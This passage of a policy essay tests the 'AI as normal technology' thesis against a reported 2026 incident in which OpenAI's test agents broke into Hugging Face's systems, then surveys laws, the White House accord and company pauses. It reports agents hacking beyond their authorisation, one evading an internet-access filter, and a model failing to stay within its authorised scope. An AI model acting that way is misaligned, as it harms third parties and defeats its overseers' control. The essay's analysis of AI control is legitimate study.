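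This difference may not matter much to defenders. According to Willison, Hugging Face concluded that a person could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the agents' advantage was speed. If so, the fixes that stop people will also stop agents, provided defenders make them quickly enough. The downloadable models that helped Hugging Face decipher the attack also support the case for resilience, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making capable AI widely available partly so that defenders have it.

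The difference matters much more for the people running the agents. OpenAI could have kept these tests on computers with no connection to the internet, which takes discipline and money but no scientific breakthrough. Most products can't be isolated this way, because an agent that books flights or repairs a company's software has to connect to other systems. Engineers would then have to rely on limits that a very capable agent is good at getting around, and Alexander doubts that monitoring and restrictions would hold in that situation.

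Narayanan and Kapoor write in their restatement that "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype "not intended for release". This detail counts against their thesis more than the break-in itself does. No customer had adopted the model, so cautious hospitals, insurers and courts had no chance to slow its use. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent with internet access is a kind of deployment. That would make their claim consistent with the incident, but companies can deploy AI in this sense without passing through any of the slow stages that make the thesis reassuring.

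The accident happened during a test, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to weed out dangerous systems. The test did reveal a dangerous system, but only after that system had harmed another company.

The legal part of their argument also depends on knowing who is responsible. Hugging Face couldn't identify whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, which a criminal or a hostile government would not do. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against unauthorised access to computers. One of his readers replied that prosecutors proved Morris's intent, whereas this case looks more like recklessness, which the law wasn't written for. Schneier also suggests that if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, it would have caused an international crisis.

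None of this meets the strict condition for refuting the thesis, which is that ordinary safeguards fail with catastrophic results. The damage was small, and Hugging Face dealt with it by ordinary means. But a company with as much expertise as any in the world failed to contain agents that it was testing because they might be good at breaking into computer systems. Such a failure is more likely if control is hard, so the events of 2026 should make us less confident that AI can be controlled well enough without a breakthrough. They are little evidence of whether AI will soon surpass people in general.

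The worm precedent is also reassuring about the outcome, but less so about how long it took to build response teams. Five weeks after the Morris worm, officials announced the first national team for responding to such attacks, which began with four part-time workers. In a history of these teams that the Foundation for American Innovation cites, Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke argue that trust was a bigger obstacle than technology. A loose network of people improvised overnight to stop the Morris worm, but such cooperation was hard to extend to a worldwide, commercial internet. Much of the world still had no such team when the Melissa virus spread in 1999, and the work of building them went on until about 2005. The Foundation, which is optimistic about learning from accidents, doubts that we will have that long this time.

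## How governments and AI companies responded

Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to handle AI much as they handled earlier technologies. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, governments rely heavily on existing law and write new rules as dangerous uses appear. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, probably with some help from automated trading. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. The essay also recommends preparing for accidents and misuse, for example by setting up early warning systems, requiring companies to report accidents and protecting whistleblowers. They warn against drastic measures such as licences for building powerful models, because these would leave a few companies in control, and a flaw in one company's model could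 then expose everyone who relied on it.

People who hold the superintelligence view expect AI to outpace institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the US government joins in running the fictional company OpenBrain only after a leaked memo reveals that the company's AI may have turned against it. A small committee then has to decide whether to stop.

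Slow legislation therefore fits both views. A government order to stop training a model would be better evidence for choosing between them, but in 2026 the decisions to stop came from companies.

### How fast the law moved

Italy's data protection authority applied an existing law to ChatGPT within four months of its release. At the end of March 2023, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and an age check.

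New laws took longer. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT came out.

| Technology | Starting point | Law or rules | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Benz's patent, 1886 | First US national car safety law, 1966 | 80 years |
| Aircraft | First powered flight, December 1903 | US Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22 years |
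| General-purpose AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU power to fine providers, August 2026 | 44 months |
| Recombinant DNA | First gene-splicing experiments, 1973 | US research guidelines, June 1976 | About 3 years |
| Nuclear weapons | First test, July 1945 | US Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 1 year |

The starting points are debatable. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, before ChatGPT, so legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already debating. Few people flew as passengers before the 1920s, so there was less to regulate. Nuclear law came quickest because the American government owned the technology and people already knew what it could do.

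Someone who expects AI to overtake institutions could reply that AI improves too quickly for years to be the right unit. METR's time horizon grew nearly 700-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. But by one measure, aircraft improved more than that before American law caught up. The Wright brothers' longest flight in 1903 covered 852 feet, and in 1923 two army pilots crossed the United States without landing, a distance about 15,000 times as long. This comparison can't settle the question, because aviation offers no precedent for a technology that does the research for its own successor.

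The EU has also postponed some of its AI rules. Its Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026.

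The EU kept to its timetable for companies that build models but delayed the rules for many organisations that use them. This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, because they think developers can't know every setting in which people will use their models. They also have doubts about the postponed rules, because labelling a whole field "high-risk" may be a mistake. One insurer might use AI to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms.

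### Laws and promises in the United States

American states acted before Congress did. California passed its law on the most powerful AI models in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter one. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. According to Mondaq's April 2026 article on the final text, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and California has since created a process for validating AI auditors.

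Like the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, these laws mostly require companies to disclose information and leave them free to build. But California's definition of a critical incident, as passed, covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody may not count, which is a large gap after the summer of 2026.

Federal policy has relied mainly on promises. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. His executive order that autumn required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold no model had reached at the time, according to Lawfare. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before their release. Officials met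 the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish them.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promised to bring in an outside auditor and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method, so a pass may mean different things at different companies.

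*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech news report from December, says that the companies have since agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and that the White House expects the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. A new Super Intelligence Force of senior officials is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time. The Justice Department has its own task force, whose duties include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

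On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The government now uses the vocabulary of the superintelligence view, but its policy requires less of companies than Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since they favour compulsory accident reporting.

Congress could change this in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. It is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

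The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Governments have agreed on hotlines for ordinary technology as well as nuclear weapons. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on one for disputes about cybercrime.

### Companies that slowed themselves down

Some of the companies' actions have less precedent. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent got around a filter on its internet access, the company paused training and most other work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned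 to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Anthropic went further in one respect, because it acted without a new incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research runs continue, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

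The industry had been discussing such steps, usually called "pacing the frontier", for months. An open letter has the same name. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, except that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause made little sense when people called for one in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about how dangerous AI might behave from the weaker models of the time. With the models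 of 2026, he argued, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

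The November essay also introduced a speed limit. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law might require 60 to 90 days.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a better model every 90 days and that each one makes its research 20% faster than the last. If staff have to use the old model for the first 14 days, they do just under 3% less research than they otherwise would. A 60-day wait reduces their research by 11%, and a 90-day wait by 17%. Anthropic's current rule would therefore barely slow its research, though a long wait required by law might matter, especially if each new model brought a larger gain.

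Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for one level of capability before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring the level by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this differently. Amodei wants a regulator that can block dangerous models. OpenAI has not explained what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

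Competition law may hinder AI companies from jointly slowing development. Rivals that agree to produce less can violate cartel law, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating their pace. This fits the thesis's expectation that existing law will adapt to AI, but here the law makes it harder for companies to be cautious.

### What the pauses are evidence of

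Scientists have paused their own work before. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the work proved safer than many had feared. By 1982, American regulators had approved insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

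The Asilomar scientists were sincere, careful and better informed than anyone else. Their pause was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it gave little indication of how dangerous the technology would turn out to be. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

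A pause in flu research is a closer parallel to Anthropic's delay. In January 2012, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals. The pause lasted a year because the scientists and their governments needed longer to agree on the conditions for resuming. Anthropic says it will also extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

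Such acts are weak evidence about which view is right. The leaders of AI companies already believe that very powerful AI is near. A frightening incident would probably lead people with that belief to pause whether or not they were right about the next ten years, so a pause is about equally likely on both views. A pause would be stronger evidence if it rested on information that outsiders can't see, such as the behaviour of unreleased models. But Amodei's two stated reasons, the attack and the reported acceleration, are largely public, so readers can weigh them without counting his reaction as further evidence.

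GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI had test evidence that the model was hard to keep within its limits. That evidence matters for the dispute about control. Shelving the model was also fairly ordinary, since drug companies regularly abandon products that fail safety tests.

A pause is better evidence of what a company believes if the company loses something by pausing. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts their competitive position, and Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* describes unease among their customers. But Semafor's Reed Albergotti, cited in the Chinese UA.News article, thinks a slower race would suit the companies because each new model costs more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused the company in 2025 of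 using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this accusation, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas this debate is open and much of the public distrusts the industry.

The pause does not reassure everyone who fears superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is still racing towards superintelligence.

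### The dispute over extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against drastic measures in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They were responding to Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He concluded that governments may need to stop companies from selling some products.

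Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that the more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be. The table applies their definition to several measures from 2026. The judgements in the table are inferences, though they do rank voluntary testing before release as relatively mild.

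| Measure | Restricts before harm? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses lawmakers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reporting laws | Hardly | Slightly | No |
| Voluntary federal review before release | Slightly | Slightly | Yes |
| Amodei's waiting period and power to block models | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Yes | Disputed | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would require ever harsher measures. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. They worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck. Its main techniques are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think other countries can match the leading models within months. A government determined to prevent this would have to restrict models that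 anyone can download, then paid access to the strongest ones, and eventually what researchers may publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail, and a society that had relied on them would have no other defenses ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give examples of governments overreaching. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software, a technology that later made online banking and shopping possible. To address the risk that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, they would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also protects against attackers who don't use AI.

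However, requiring approval before use is a normal way to regulate dangerous technology, even though it is precautionary. Lawfare's article on the 2023 executive order gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which has to approve a new type of aeroplane before it carries passengers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that inspectors know what to test on an aeroplane because it has a known purpose, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. This answer is strong for misuse by customers, but weaker for a model that breaks out of its developer's own tests.

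The July attack also weakens their objection that restrictions punish the wrong people. When they made it in May, they were thinking mainly of criminals who misuse a company's tools. But OpenAI's own agents did the damage in July, so a rule about how OpenAI runs its tests would burden the company responsible.

*Radical Optionality* challenges the thesis less directly. It argues that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now, because there is a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such AI could do. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they want governments to have more technical expertise and be ready to change course. But they admit that some measures they favour, such as promoting openly released models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government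 can't fully hedge between the two views on open models, because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

Their alternative, resilience, also depends on governments doing things they have so far done badly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government is not known for passing laws, funding defences and coordinating agencies quickly. Protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires all three, whereas a president can issue an executive order alone. If resilience takes many years to build, that strengthens Amodei's argument, which is about gaining time. But if freely available models stay only a few months behind the leaders, a slowdown confined to American companies would give hospitals little more than those months to prepare. Gaining Amodei's extra year or two would probably require Chinese developers to slow down as well.
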